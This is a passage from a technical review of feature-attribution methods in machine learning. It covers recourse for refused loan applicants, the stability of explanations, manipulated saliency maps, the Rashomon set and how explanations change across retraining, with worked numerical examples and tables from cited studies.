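Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three sets of small images. Average accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%, excluding the abalone task, which predicts a number. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the network's score. This gave them the correct answers to two questions: whether raising the feature increased the score more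 than lowering it, and whether the score was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions, using 40 cut-offs.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

Some of this failure probably comes from how attributions are interpreted in the test, where an attribution above the cut-off counts as a prediction that raising the feature will raise the score. For f(x) = x at x = −1, with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives −1 because the feature is below its baseline, even though raising it would raise the score. The experiments centred the tabular features on zero, so many values were below a zero baseline. This cannot happen when the baseline is each feature's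 minimum, and that baseline generally gave better results. A more careful user would divide the attribution by the feature's value minus its baseline. Still, Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses the simpler interpretation.

The image results are also narrow, because each question was about a single pixel and a watermark covers many. The experiments are good evidence against a common way of using SHAP and Integrated Gradients on ordinary networks, but they don't show that every way of using these methods would fail.

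### Advice for a refused applicant

Recourse is the ability to turn a refusal into an approval by changing one's circumstances. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested whether attributions help people do this. They trained lending models on public credit data and listed each refused applicant's four highest-scoring features, much as a lender would. Then they checked whether changing any one of these features would lead to approval, counting only changes that are possible for a person.

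With logistic regression on a home-equity dataset, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no feature that would have helped the applicant if changed alone. Many of these lists had no such feature to include, because no possible change would have helped 22.2% of the refused applicants, and another 36.8% would have had to change several features together. Among the remaining 41.0%, whom a single change could help, SHAP lists included a helpful feature for just over half and LIME lists for fewer than one in five.

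The impossibility theorem doesn't explain this result, because logistic regression is among the simplest models. An attribution can correctly credit a feature that nobody can change, such as age, or one that no permitted change would move far enough to alter the decision. More complex models add another difficulty, because a notice that lists "income" or "credit use" gives neither the direction nor the size of the change needed. On a different dataset, a model built from many decision trees refused an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 and would have approved the same person only if that income fell by at least 581. Another applicant, who was using 99% of their available credit, would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%.

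Cheon and colleagues propose a different score, the share of possible changes to a feature that lead to approval. Suppose an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve them with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0. Every feature with a positive score has at least one change that leads to approval, so the score's perfect result in their tests follows from its definition. The score still depends on someone correctly specifying what people can change.

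*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, in general, no single attribution method can always point towards useful changes (recourse) and also change only slightly when the input changes slightly (robustness). For example, when an applicant is between two approval regions, one above and one below, the useful direction switches at the midpoint, so the attribution has to jump there or give no direction. One workaround the paper discusses is to return several attributions instead of one.

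### Querying the model directly

The responsiveness score works by running the model on changed inputs, which Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend. Users who want to know how the model's score behaves near x can run the model on inputs near x.

The user can check whether a feature matters by trying random values in the range and seeing whether the score ever changes. This test never flags a feature that doesn't matter, but it can miss a change confined to a narrow interval. To rule that out, the user needs a limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose the score can change by at most 0.01 when the feature changes by 0.01, and the user wants to detect a score change of 0.01 within a range 0.05 wide. If such a change exists, the score must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of the range, so eleven random queries will detect it more than 90% of the time.

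The number of model runs required grows exponentially with the number of features that may need to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs. That is practical for many models, but testing the thousands of pixels in a photograph this way is not. The limit on how fast the score can change is also an assumption, and developers of ordinary networks seldom know a useful value for it.

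Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that researchers should begin with the question they want an explanation to answer. They regard an explanation as a statistic that summarises a complicated function, much as an average summarises a dataset. People often misread p-values even though these have an exact meaning, and they consider attributions even easier to misread because "important" has no agreed meaning. They contrast attributions with counterfactual explanations, which answer the definite question of what would have to change for the prediction to be different.

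### When an attribution does carry information

Some positive results hold for users who know more about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* considers all models in some class that give the same prediction at x. The paper calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of scores, on a random sample of other inputs, that the prediction alone allows.

By this standard, the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. Knowing that the model is almost a straight line doesn't help, since a tiny wiggle at x can give the gradient any value. Limiting the slope doesn't help either, but the gradient becomes informative if we also limit how quickly the slope can change. For example, if the slope can change by at most 1 for each unit of x, then a slope of 2 at x = 1 guarantees that the score keeps rising until x = 3.

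SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when the depth has a known limit. A sufficiently deep tree can change its scores on any finite sample while keeping the same Shapley values at x, because it can isolate each sampled input in its own tiny region. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ regions, so it can't isolate every input in a large enough sample. Being informative in this sense is a very weak property, since SHAP has it for trees of depth 50 even though the proof relies on a sample of about 2⁵⁰ inputs. The paper describes informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

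Collecting attributions for more inputs does not make the uninformative cases informative, at least for a user who wants certainty. A user who will accept a statement about averages can learn more, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with the smallest averages. This can remove a feature the model depends on, even when the feature's average is exactly zero.

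Suppose two sensors always agree and are on half the time. A model's score is 0 when both are off, 1 when both are on, 1 when only sensor 1 is on, and 2 when only sensor 2 is on. Sensor 1's marginal Shapley value is zero on every record, even though switching sensor 1 alone always changes the score by 1. Turning it on raises the score when sensor 2 is off and lowers it when sensor 2 is on. These effects cancel out because the calculation includes combinations of sensor states that never occur.

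The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the attributions, so that the sensors sometimes disagree. Sensor 1's average then becomes 0.25. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature whose attributions are zero across all such combinations has no effect on the score for those combinations, and that a small average means the model loses little without the feature. The result also holds for KernelSHAP, no matter how poorly it approximates the true Shapley values. This justifies discarding a feature, but a refused applicant can't use it to work out which way to change one.

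### From the model to the world

Scientists who train a model on brain scans or rainfall records usually want to learn about brains or rainfall. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an explanation of the model does not also explain the brain or the rainfall, however accurate the model and however faithful the explanation.

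A scientist measures a model's accuracy by comparing its outputs with outcomes in the world, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison examines how the phenomenon being modeled produces its outcomes, so passing both cannot establish that the model works the same way as the phenomenon.

Oh and Jin discuss three cases, ordered from the model that agrees least with the world to the one that agrees most. The first is a study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. The maps were right about the networks, because swapping these markers between images changed the score far more than swapping random patches of the same size. But the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals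 the networks lost about half their performance. A saliency map does not show whether a highlighted region is a marker or a diseased lung, so recognising the networks' mistake took knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from.

Testing at more hospitals exposed that shortcut, but it would not expose a shortcut that works at every hospital. Suppose sick patients always lie differently on the table from healthy ones. A model that relies on posture would then make the same predictions everywhere as a model that relies on signs of disease. A faithful explanation could show which model uses posture, but someone would still have to know that posture is not part of the disease. If nobody knew, a sick patient lying as healthy patients do, or a ward that positions everyone identically, would provide the deciding evidence.

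In the last case, the model agrees with the phenomenon on every input, but different mechanisms can still produce the same outputs, as Claude's method of addition and carrying the 1 do. Oh and Jin conclude that accuracy and faithfulness cannot justify a claim about causal, mechanistic or counterfactual structure. That conclusion seems too broad for a model that agrees on every input. If those inputs include ones that an experimenter has changed, the model would correctly predict the effects of the changes, and only the mechanism in between would remain unknown. We rarely have such evidence for real models, so this objection does little to help anyone working from ordinary records.

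One reply is to build causal assumptions into the model, so that it can only represent mechanisms of the right form. Oh and Jin answer that the scientist has then supplied the structure instead of discovering it, and that the model may still carry out each step differently from the real mechanism. They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses. A claim that a feature might be part of the mechanism becomes worth pursuing when it fits established theory or matches systems that scientists already understand. Scientists can then test the claim with experiments on the phenomenon itself. Oh and Jin leave open what counts as enough support.

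Some scientific questions, however, are about associations in the world rather than mechanism. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, show how to use a model to estimate these associations with a margin of error. In their example, a researcher asks what maths grade to expect from a student with a given grade in Portuguese. She trains a neural network on many facts about students, then averages its predictions over realistic students with each Portuguese grade. Repeating this with different models and samples gives a confidence band, which is narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20 and wide elsewhere because few students have those grades. The band depends on the assumption that the training procedure is right on average, which nobody can check.

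This works because an accurate model approximates the expected grade, which is what she asked about. She cannot learn from this whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a student's maths. Freiesleben and colleagues say that for that she would need data from an intervention or strong causal assumptions, for example that she has measured everything that influences both grades.

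## Should explanations stay the same when inputs and outputs barely change?

People usually apply an attribution beyond the input it describes. A doctor who learns which part of a scan a model relied on will expect it to rely on the same part of a nearly identical scan. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned this expectation into a requirement that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They argue that an explanation is valid around an input only if it stays roughly constant there. Otherwise, people can't use it in place of the model to predict what the model will do with a similar input.

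They measure stability with a local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in the attributions per unit of change in the input:

L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for x, and the bars give the size of the difference between two lists. If changing the input by 0.1 can change the attributions by 0.5, L is at least 5. A lower L means more stable attributions, but no single value is right for every purpose, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use L only to compare methods.

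Most of the methods the researchers tested did badly. Adding a little noise to a handwritten digit barely moved the classifier's probability, but it sometimes changed the LIME and occlusion maps dramatically. The researchers also took a photograph of a bull mastiff and searched for a nearly indistinguishable copy with the most different gradient map. The classifier gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 in one picture and 0.7307 in the other, yet the two maps looked very different. This search looks for the worst case, so most small changes to the photograph may change the map much less.

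### Allowing for changes in the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that this measure assumes a model behaves the same way on similar inputs. They trained a small network on points arranged in circles and found neighbouring points with the same predicted class but very different internal activity. Some of these points produced activity resembling that of the other class. A faithful explanation should differ between such neighbouring points.

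They therefore compare the change in the explanation with a change in the model. They start with the relative change in the attributions,

Δφ = ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖,

where the division is feature by feature, and divide it by one of three quantities:

- relative input stability = Δφ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖
- relative representation stability = Δφ / ‖(a(x) − a(x′)) / a(x)‖, where a(x) is the network's internal activity
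- relative output stability = Δφ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, where z(x) is the output logits.

Each measure takes the largest ratio among nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Despite the names, a higher number means less stability.

Agarwal and colleagues tried these measures on models of credit risk, bail decisions and income. For each of the three datasets, they took 100 test cases, made 50 slightly altered copies of each, and explained them all with seven methods, one of which assigned importance at random as a control. No method was completely stable. On the representation and output measures, SmoothGrad was the most stable, by 12.7% on average. One would expect this even if SmoothGrad didn't describe the models best, because it averages the gradient over many noisy copies of each input, and neighbouring inputs have nearly the same distribution of copies.

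### An exact explanation can be unstable

The two-sensor alarm, f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂), shows that correct explanations can be very unstable. Suppose both readings rise from 0.49 to 0.51. The score rises by only 0.02, from 0.98 to its maximum of 1, but the gradient falls from (1, 1) to (0, 0) because the score can't rise any further. Both gradients are correct, yet the attributions have changed by √2, or about 1.41, in both absolute and relative terms. Each measure divides that number by a different quantity.

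| Measure | Divisor | Result for the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz constant | 0.028 | 50 |
| Relative input stability | 0.058 | 25 |
| Relative output stability | 0.02 | 71 |
| Relative representation stability | 1 | 1.4 |

The output measure, which treats the score as a logit, gives the worst result of the four, even though Agarwal and colleagues designed it to allow for the model's behaviour. It does badly because the slope can change completely while the output hardly moves. The representation measure does much better in this case. That result is for a network that computes the alarm as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), whose one internal unit drops from 0.02 to 0, so the measure reflects the change. In a network that computes the same alarm as (x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), one unit starts at zero, so its relative change is undefined.

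A method that returns (0.5, 0.5) for every input scores a perfect 0 on all four measures. It would do so for any other model too, including an alarm that ignores sensor 2. So stability is not sufficient for faithfulness, and the exact gradient shows that it is not necessary either.

*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) makes the same argument with a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests. Suppose a lender's tree first checks whether an applicant's income is above 30,000. If it is, the tree then uses only credit history, and if not, only late payments. Applicants earning 29,900 and 30,100 may have otherwise identical files and receive the same score, but the tree scored the first on late payments and the second on credit history. The same explanation would therefore be false for at least one of them.

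How stable an explanation is also depends on what it describes. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, changes only from (0.49, 0.49) to (0.5, 0.5) when the alarm reaches its ceiling, because it describes the whole rise from zero, and most of that rise is the same for both inputs. Its relative output stability is about 1.4, compared with 71 for the gradient. Neither explanation is wrong, so this difference is no reason to trust one method over the other.

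### Why people want stability anyway

Zhou and colleagues still think stability has value, because explanations that vary slowly are easier to understand, whether or not they are correct. Users read explanations for only some inputs and generalise from those. In one of their examples, SHAP gave the word "memorable" an importance of 0.48 in a film review. A reader might conclude that words at least as positive would get an importance of at least 0.48, but that held only 3.1% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, the reader would have to allow anything from −0.01 to 1, which is too wide a range to be useful.

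Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that the answer depends on the user's purpose. A developer tracing a fault wants to know everything that influenced the output, including background noise that matters only for that image. A scientist trying to learn about the phenomenon behind the data wants the features that the model uses consistently, and may reasonably ask for an explanation that is more stable than the model itself. Such an explanation leaves out some of what the model did on that input, so it should be presented as a claim about how the model behaves across similar inputs.

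Instability is also a useful warning. If an explanation changes sharply between two similar inputs, the likely causes are that the model behaves differently on them, that the method's random sampling gave different results, or that someone manipulated the explanation. The change provides information about the model only in the first case.

A model's smoothness limits how unstable some explanations can be. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) proves this for SHAP, RISE and methods that remove one feature at a time. If the score changes by at most K times the distance between nearby inputs, exact Shapley values change by at most 2√d × K times that distance, where d is the number of features. For the alarm, K is √2 and d is 2, so the limit is 4 times the distance. In the example above, the Shapley values change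 by only 0.5 times the distance.

Their theorem also covers models that are smooth for most pairs of nearby inputs but not all. The explanations are then stable for most pairs too, though possibly for fewer than the model is smooth for, because SHAP also runs the model on inputs with features removed. In their experiments, training networks to be smoother made the explanations more stable. The plain gradient can still be unstable when the score is smooth, as with the alarm, whose slope jumps even though its score never does.

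### Different answers from the same method

LIME and KernelSHAP usually work from random samples, so they can explain the same model's prediction differently from one run to the next. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, measured this on four networks that detect malicious software or flaws in code. They ran each method three times on the same inputs and recorded what fraction of the top features two runs shared, using the top 10 features, or the top 50 for the network that reads raw app code.

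| Method | Android apps (listed properties) | PDF files | Android apps (raw code) | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 48% | 45% | 4% | 45% |
| LEMNA | 42% | 30% | 2% | 42% |
| SHAP | 26% | 41% | 1% | 44% |
| Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LEMNA resembles LIME but was made for security work, and LRP passes the score back through the network's layers much as DeepLIFT does. Repeated runs of the sampling methods always shared fewer than half of their top features, and almost none on raw app code. LIME and LEMNA used 500 altered inputs per explanation, which was few for that task because some apps had more than 500,000 features. The perfect scores in the last row show only that the methods repeat the same arithmetic, since a program that always listed features alphabetically would also score 100%.

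The problem persists on much smaller inputs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the input fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time drawing 100 new background records to fill in missing features. On a credit dataset with 10 features, two runs on a neural network disagreed about the most important feature 42.9% of the time. Choosing the records more carefully reduced this to 32.0%. Results were far better on two smaller datasets, where the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96% to 97% of runs. Even there, they found a refused applicant for whom two runs shared none of their top three features. One run listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length, while the other listed savings, current account status and credit history.

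Whether a test detects this depends on what it compares. Hwang and colleagues used randomly generated explanations to set a reference level for each measure. The overall distance between two runs' attributions almost never exceeded its reference level, which makes SHAP look stable. But on the credit dataset, disagreement about the top three features exceeded its reference level in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and the sampling method. When several features have nearly equal attributions, a tiny change in the numbers can reorder them, which changes the explanation for a refused applicant who sees only the order.

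One popular remedy is to replace the random background records with a few weighted averages of similar records. This made repeated runs agree closely, but it also moved the explanations away from those Hwang and colleagues obtained with the full training data. For a decision tree, disagreement with the full-data explanations about the top three features exceeded the threshold in 89% of cases, compared with 6% for ordinary random sampling. They point out that a compressed background changes what a missing feature means, so these explanations may be good answers to a different question. A user who wanted the full-data answer would get a wrong one on every run, and the agreement between runs would make it look reliable.

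When an explanation changes, Patel (2026) suggests in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, it helps to rerun the method on the unchanged input and treat any movement in the attributions as the noise level. Patel rounded people's ages into three, five or ten bands before passing them to a fixed model of income. KernelSHAP's attribution for age moved by 2.4 to 59 times its noise level. LIME's moved by more than its noise level in only two of six versions, both with three bands, and without the comparison the other four changes would also have looked like effects of the rounding.

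In Patel's study, repeated KernelSHAP runs ranked the 12 features almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.997, and LIME was about five times as noisy. KernelSHAP's rankings were much less consistent in Hwang and colleagues' study, probably in part because they redrew the background records, while Patel's repeats varied the sampled sets of features. Patel's study also shows that a stable prediction is poor evidence of a stable explanation. Rounding changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94% kept the same predicted class and had a large change in KernelSHAP's attribution for age. Some of that change is correct because the rounded age is a different input, and the top three features typically stayed the same.

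Averaging more samples reduces the noise, but large reductions take many samples. For SmoothGrad, Agarwal and colleagues proved in their 2021 work on LIME and SmoothGrad that the number of samples needed grows with the square of the accuracy required, so halving the error takes four times as many. Estimating the noise takes less work. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), which measures how clearly repeated runs separate one feature's attributions from another's, found that its results for LIME and SHAP depended little on the number of runs, although using only five somewhat inflated them on one dataset.

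### Manipulated explanations

Explanations can vary because of sampling noise, but someone can also change them on purpose. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that changes to a photograph too small for people to see can dramatically alter a classifier's attributions without changing the predicted label. The result held for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. They worry that if a doctor uses a heat map to decide where to take a biopsy, a tampered image could move the highlighted region without changing the diagnosis.

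Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that the manipulator can also choose what the new map looks like. They altered a picture of a dog so that its explanation looked like the one for a picture of a cat, and altered another picture so that its map spelled out a sentence saying the explanation had been manipulated. This worked for six attribution methods, and the classifier's outputs typically changed by about a thousandth.

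They trace the problem to curvature. Images that get exactly the same score form a surface, and the gradient at any image points straight out from it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the score unchanged but turns the gradient in a new direction. Networks built from ReLU units are full of such bends, like the one in the alarm where the readings add up to 1. A photograph has so many pixels that a manipulator can choose from a great many directions in which to change it.

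The manipulated gradient map is still the exact slope of the score at the altered image, but it no longer supports the usual interpretation that the highlighted pixels show the object or region the model recognised.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a model's owner who manipulates its explanations. LIME and SHAP learn about a model from altered inputs, many of which look unlike real data. A lender can therefore build a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves differently on the altered inputs. The explanations then look harmless because they describe the model's behaviour on inputs that no applicant would submit. Measuring stability would not expose the discrimination, because similar applicants could all get the same harmless-looking explanation.

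Warnecke and colleagues describe practical obstacles to manipulating explanations. Manipulating a gradient map requires access to the network's weights, and hiding a biased model requires control over how the system answers queries. Tiny changes are also impossible when a feature can only be present or absent, as in many security systems, and changing a program's code at random is likely to break it. They conclude that none of the six methods they compared is safe from manipulation, but that the size of the threat is hard to judge.

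### Smoothing the explanation

If sharp bends make a gradient unstable, rounding them off should help. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the explanation from a copy of the network in which a smooth curve replaces each ReLU:

softplus(u) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βu)).

With a large β, the activation is almost the original ReLU, and it becomes a gentler curve as β decreases. The most a gradient's direction can turn over a given distance along the surface is provably proportional to β. With β around 1, the maps for manipulated images were again close to the originals. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explanations were also much less effective. The original network still makes the predictions, so its accuracy is unchanged.

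SmoothGrad has a similar effect. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) prove that its local Lipschitz constant is at most G/(2σ), where G is the steepest slope of the model and σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. For the alarm with σ = 0.5, this limit is 1.41. As the readings rise from 0.49 to 0.51, SmoothGrad's attributions fall from about (0.51, 0.51) to (0.49, 0.49), whereas the gradient falls from (1, 1) to (0, 0).

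The smoothed numbers are a correct average of the slope over a neighbourhood that includes inputs on both sides of the bend, not the slope at either point. That average may be what the user wants, but a user who needs to know whether this particular alarm has reached its ceiling can no longer tell from the attribution. Adding more noise makes the explanation steadier still by averaging over inputs that are less and less related to the one being explained.

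### Guarantees for a list of features

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, examine the stability of predictions rather than attributions. They treat an explanation as a list of the most important features, mask everything else, and ask whether the prediction stays the same when more features are uncovered. In one example, the classifier predicts "loggerhead sea turtle" from only the patches of a photograph that LIME selects. Uncovering three more patches changes the prediction to "coral reef", which suggests that the list left out something important.

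The stability rate measures soft stability, the probability that the prediction stays the same when up to r more randomly chosen features are added to the explanation's list. Hard stability requires that no such addition changes the prediction, and checking every combination is usually infeasible.

The rate is easy to estimate by sampling. Draw N random additions, run the model on each, and count how often the answer stays the same. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true rate if

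N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

However many features the input has, 738 runs are enough to estimate the share of additions that change the answer, within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. If none of 59 sampled additions changes the answer, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of all additions do. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying hard stability, but a rare addition could still change the answer.

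The stability rate can be high even when a single omitted feature can change the prediction. Each photograph is divided into 196 patches, and the explanation lists the top quarter, leaving out 147. There are 10,879 ways to uncover up to two of the omitted patches, and any given patch appears in only 147 of them. If uncovering one particular patch always changed the prediction, and uncovering any others never did, the stability rate would still be 98.6%.

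The guarantee also uses the model's prediction from the listed features alone as its baseline, and this may differ from the original prediction. For example, the brain scan model tends to predict "healthy" when patches are blacked out. A poor explanation of a tumour diagnosis might keep only irrelevant patches, so that the model predicts "healthy" and continues to do so as more irrelevant patches return. That explanation could have an excellent stability rate, so a tester should also check its sufficiency.

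In Jin and colleagues' experiments, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates on images, and every method did better than a random list. On short texts, the methods were harder to tell apart.

Certifying soft stability takes computing time but does not reduce accuracy, because it works on the original model. An earlier method by Xue and colleagues certifies hard stability only for a smoothed classifier, which averages its predictions over many copies of the input, keeping each feature in a copy with probability λ. The guarantee covers at most 1/(2λ) added features, which is one feature when λ is 1/2 and two when λ is 1/4. At λ = 1/4, the classifiers lost a good deal of accuracy.

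Milder smoothing, which keeps at least half of the features, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. Image and text transformers lost accuracy more gradually than the convolutional networks, probably because their training already involves hiding parts of the input. Jin and colleagues also prove that smoothing multiplies the gap between 100% and their lower bound on the stability rate by λ, so a bound of 80% becomes 90% when λ is 0.5. The higher bound applies only to the smoothed classifier.

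## Do explanations survive retraining or a change of model?

Developers retrain models on newer data, fine-tune them, or replace one type of model with another. The new model may be as accurate as the old one and give nearly everyone the same answer as before, yet its explanations may differ. This difference is an error only if an explanation doesn't match the model it describes.

### The Rashomon set

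In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of these models. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define it as

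R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε },

where F is the family of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's error on data held back from training, L* is the lowest error in the family, and ε is a tolerance. If the best model is wrong 5% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 6% of the time. Nobody can list the whole set for a neural network, so researchers train many networks and keep the good ones. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that ordinary development does much the same, because trying out settings and random seeds leaves an institution with many near-optimal models.

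Two of these models can make identical predictions but have different correct explanations. In the building whose two sensors always agree, suppose one alarm reads only sensor 1, another reads only sensor 2, and a third averages them. All three give the same output on every record from the building. When both sensors have fired, the alarms' marginal Shapley values with a baseline of zero are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and each is correct for its alarm. If the owner replaces the first alarm with the second, the explanation should change from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

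Conditional Shapley values, which use only combinations of readings that occur, split the credit equally between the sensors for all three alarms. They therefore stay the same when the alarm is replaced, but the owner can't use them to find out which sensor the new alarm depends on.

### A changed model or a noisy method?

An explanation can also change after retraining because the explanation method drew different random samples. To separate the two causes, Hwang and colleagues first retrained the model with new seeds while keeping SHAP's background records fixed, then kept the model fixed and redrew the records. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on datasets of 392 and 988 people, while redrawing the records changed them more on two datasets of about 45,000. The separation is imperfect because they could not always control the seed for SHAP's own sampling of feature sets.

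Methods without random sampling avoid this problem. Apicella and colleagues used four of them, including the gradient and Integrated Gradients, on pools of 100 networks. In each pool, they varied one source of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). They then compared the top features of networks that predicted the same class for the same input. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap most. On images, the effects of the three sources differed less.

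New initial weights also made the networks' accuracy more variable, so fewer of them came within a given tolerance of the best. The smallest Rashomon sets often contained the most varied explanations, so the number of good models is a poor predictor of how much their explanations disagree.

### Fine-tuning on chest X-rays

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared explanations before and after fine-tuning. They took three image networks and trained them to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including pneumonia and tuberculosis. For the first ten passes through the data, they trained only the final layers, and for the next ten they also adjusted earlier ones. They compared each network's maps after pass 8 with its maps after pass 19. By then, every network had an AUC above 99%. (AUC is the probability that a model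 scores a random positive case above a random negative one.)

The study used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times, to exclude changes that came from correcting mistakes. The maps were made with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two methods related to Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position in a layer by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives each channel a weight based on higher-order gradients. Overlap is the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in either. Correlation compares the full maps, including their shading.

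| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | **0.777** | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | **0.690** | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | **0.403** | **0.506** |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3's explanations are the most stable under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201's are the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that anyone who calls a network's explanations stable should name the attribution method. They recommend DenseNet201 where explanations matter, because its overlap hardly depends on the method.

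The correlations weaken that recommendation. Measured by correlation, ResNet50V2 is the most stable network under both methods, although its overlap is the lowest. Overlap tends to be higher for maps that highlight large areas. Two unrelated maps that each cover 80% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.67, compared with 0.11 if each covers 20%. Anyone claiming that explanations are stable therefore has to specify the measure as well as the method.

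Low overlap also doesn't mean that a map was wrong. Fine-tuning changed the weights and raised each network's AUC from about 97%, so the networks may have begun to use different parts of the image. A tester could check this by covering the highlighted regions and comparing how much the score drops before and after fine-tuning.

### Changing the type of model

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) varies the type of model while keeping the predicted class and the explanation method fixed. The study trained four models built from decision trees and one linear model, logistic regression, on each of 24 tabular datasets. It then compared the models' SHAP rankings in 93,510 pairs, using only the test cases that all five models put in the same class (about 68%).

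The average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. Sampling noise explains little of the disagreement between models. Repeating SHAP on one tree model gave identical values, and for logistic regression the variance between repeats was about a twentieth of the variance between models.

The loan example shows why the type of model matters. A tree can represent the joint effect of heavy credit use and a short credit history, but a linear model has to give heavy credit use the same effect for every applicant. Even when both models reject the same applicant, their explanations should differ because the models use different formulas.

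On COMPAS data, the tree-based model XGBoost and logistic regression both classified certain defendants as high-risk, but the most important feature was prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression. Among 200 people in a census dataset whom both models placed in the same income class, the top three features differed between the models for all but one. Sex was consistently among the top three for logistic regression, while marital status, relationship and occupation ranked highest for XGBoost.

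These models predict the same class but not necessarily the same score. One may output a risk of 51% and another 95%, so their explanations differ partly because they explain different scores. Logistic regression was also less accurate than XGBoost, averaging 79.2% compared with 82.7%.

Thackshanaramana's central evidence is a test on 20 datasets in which every model trained on the same records. Explanations from two XGBoost models with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 for XGBoost and logistic regression. But the study used XGBoost's default settings, which do not sample rows or features at random, so changing the seed probably produced the same model again. The perfect correlation is therefore weak evidence about retraining. Neural networks also fit the account poorly, since two networks of the same type had an average correlation of 0.552, barely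 above the 0.509 between networks and trees.

### Correlated features in gradient boosting

XGBoost uses gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) traces unstable SHAP rankings to this sequence. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information. The first tree splits on one of them, and a tiny numerical difference decides which. The remaining errors then slightly favour that feature, so later trees tend to split on it again. With another seed, the first tree may split on the other feature, which can change the SHAP ranking while hardly changing the predictions.

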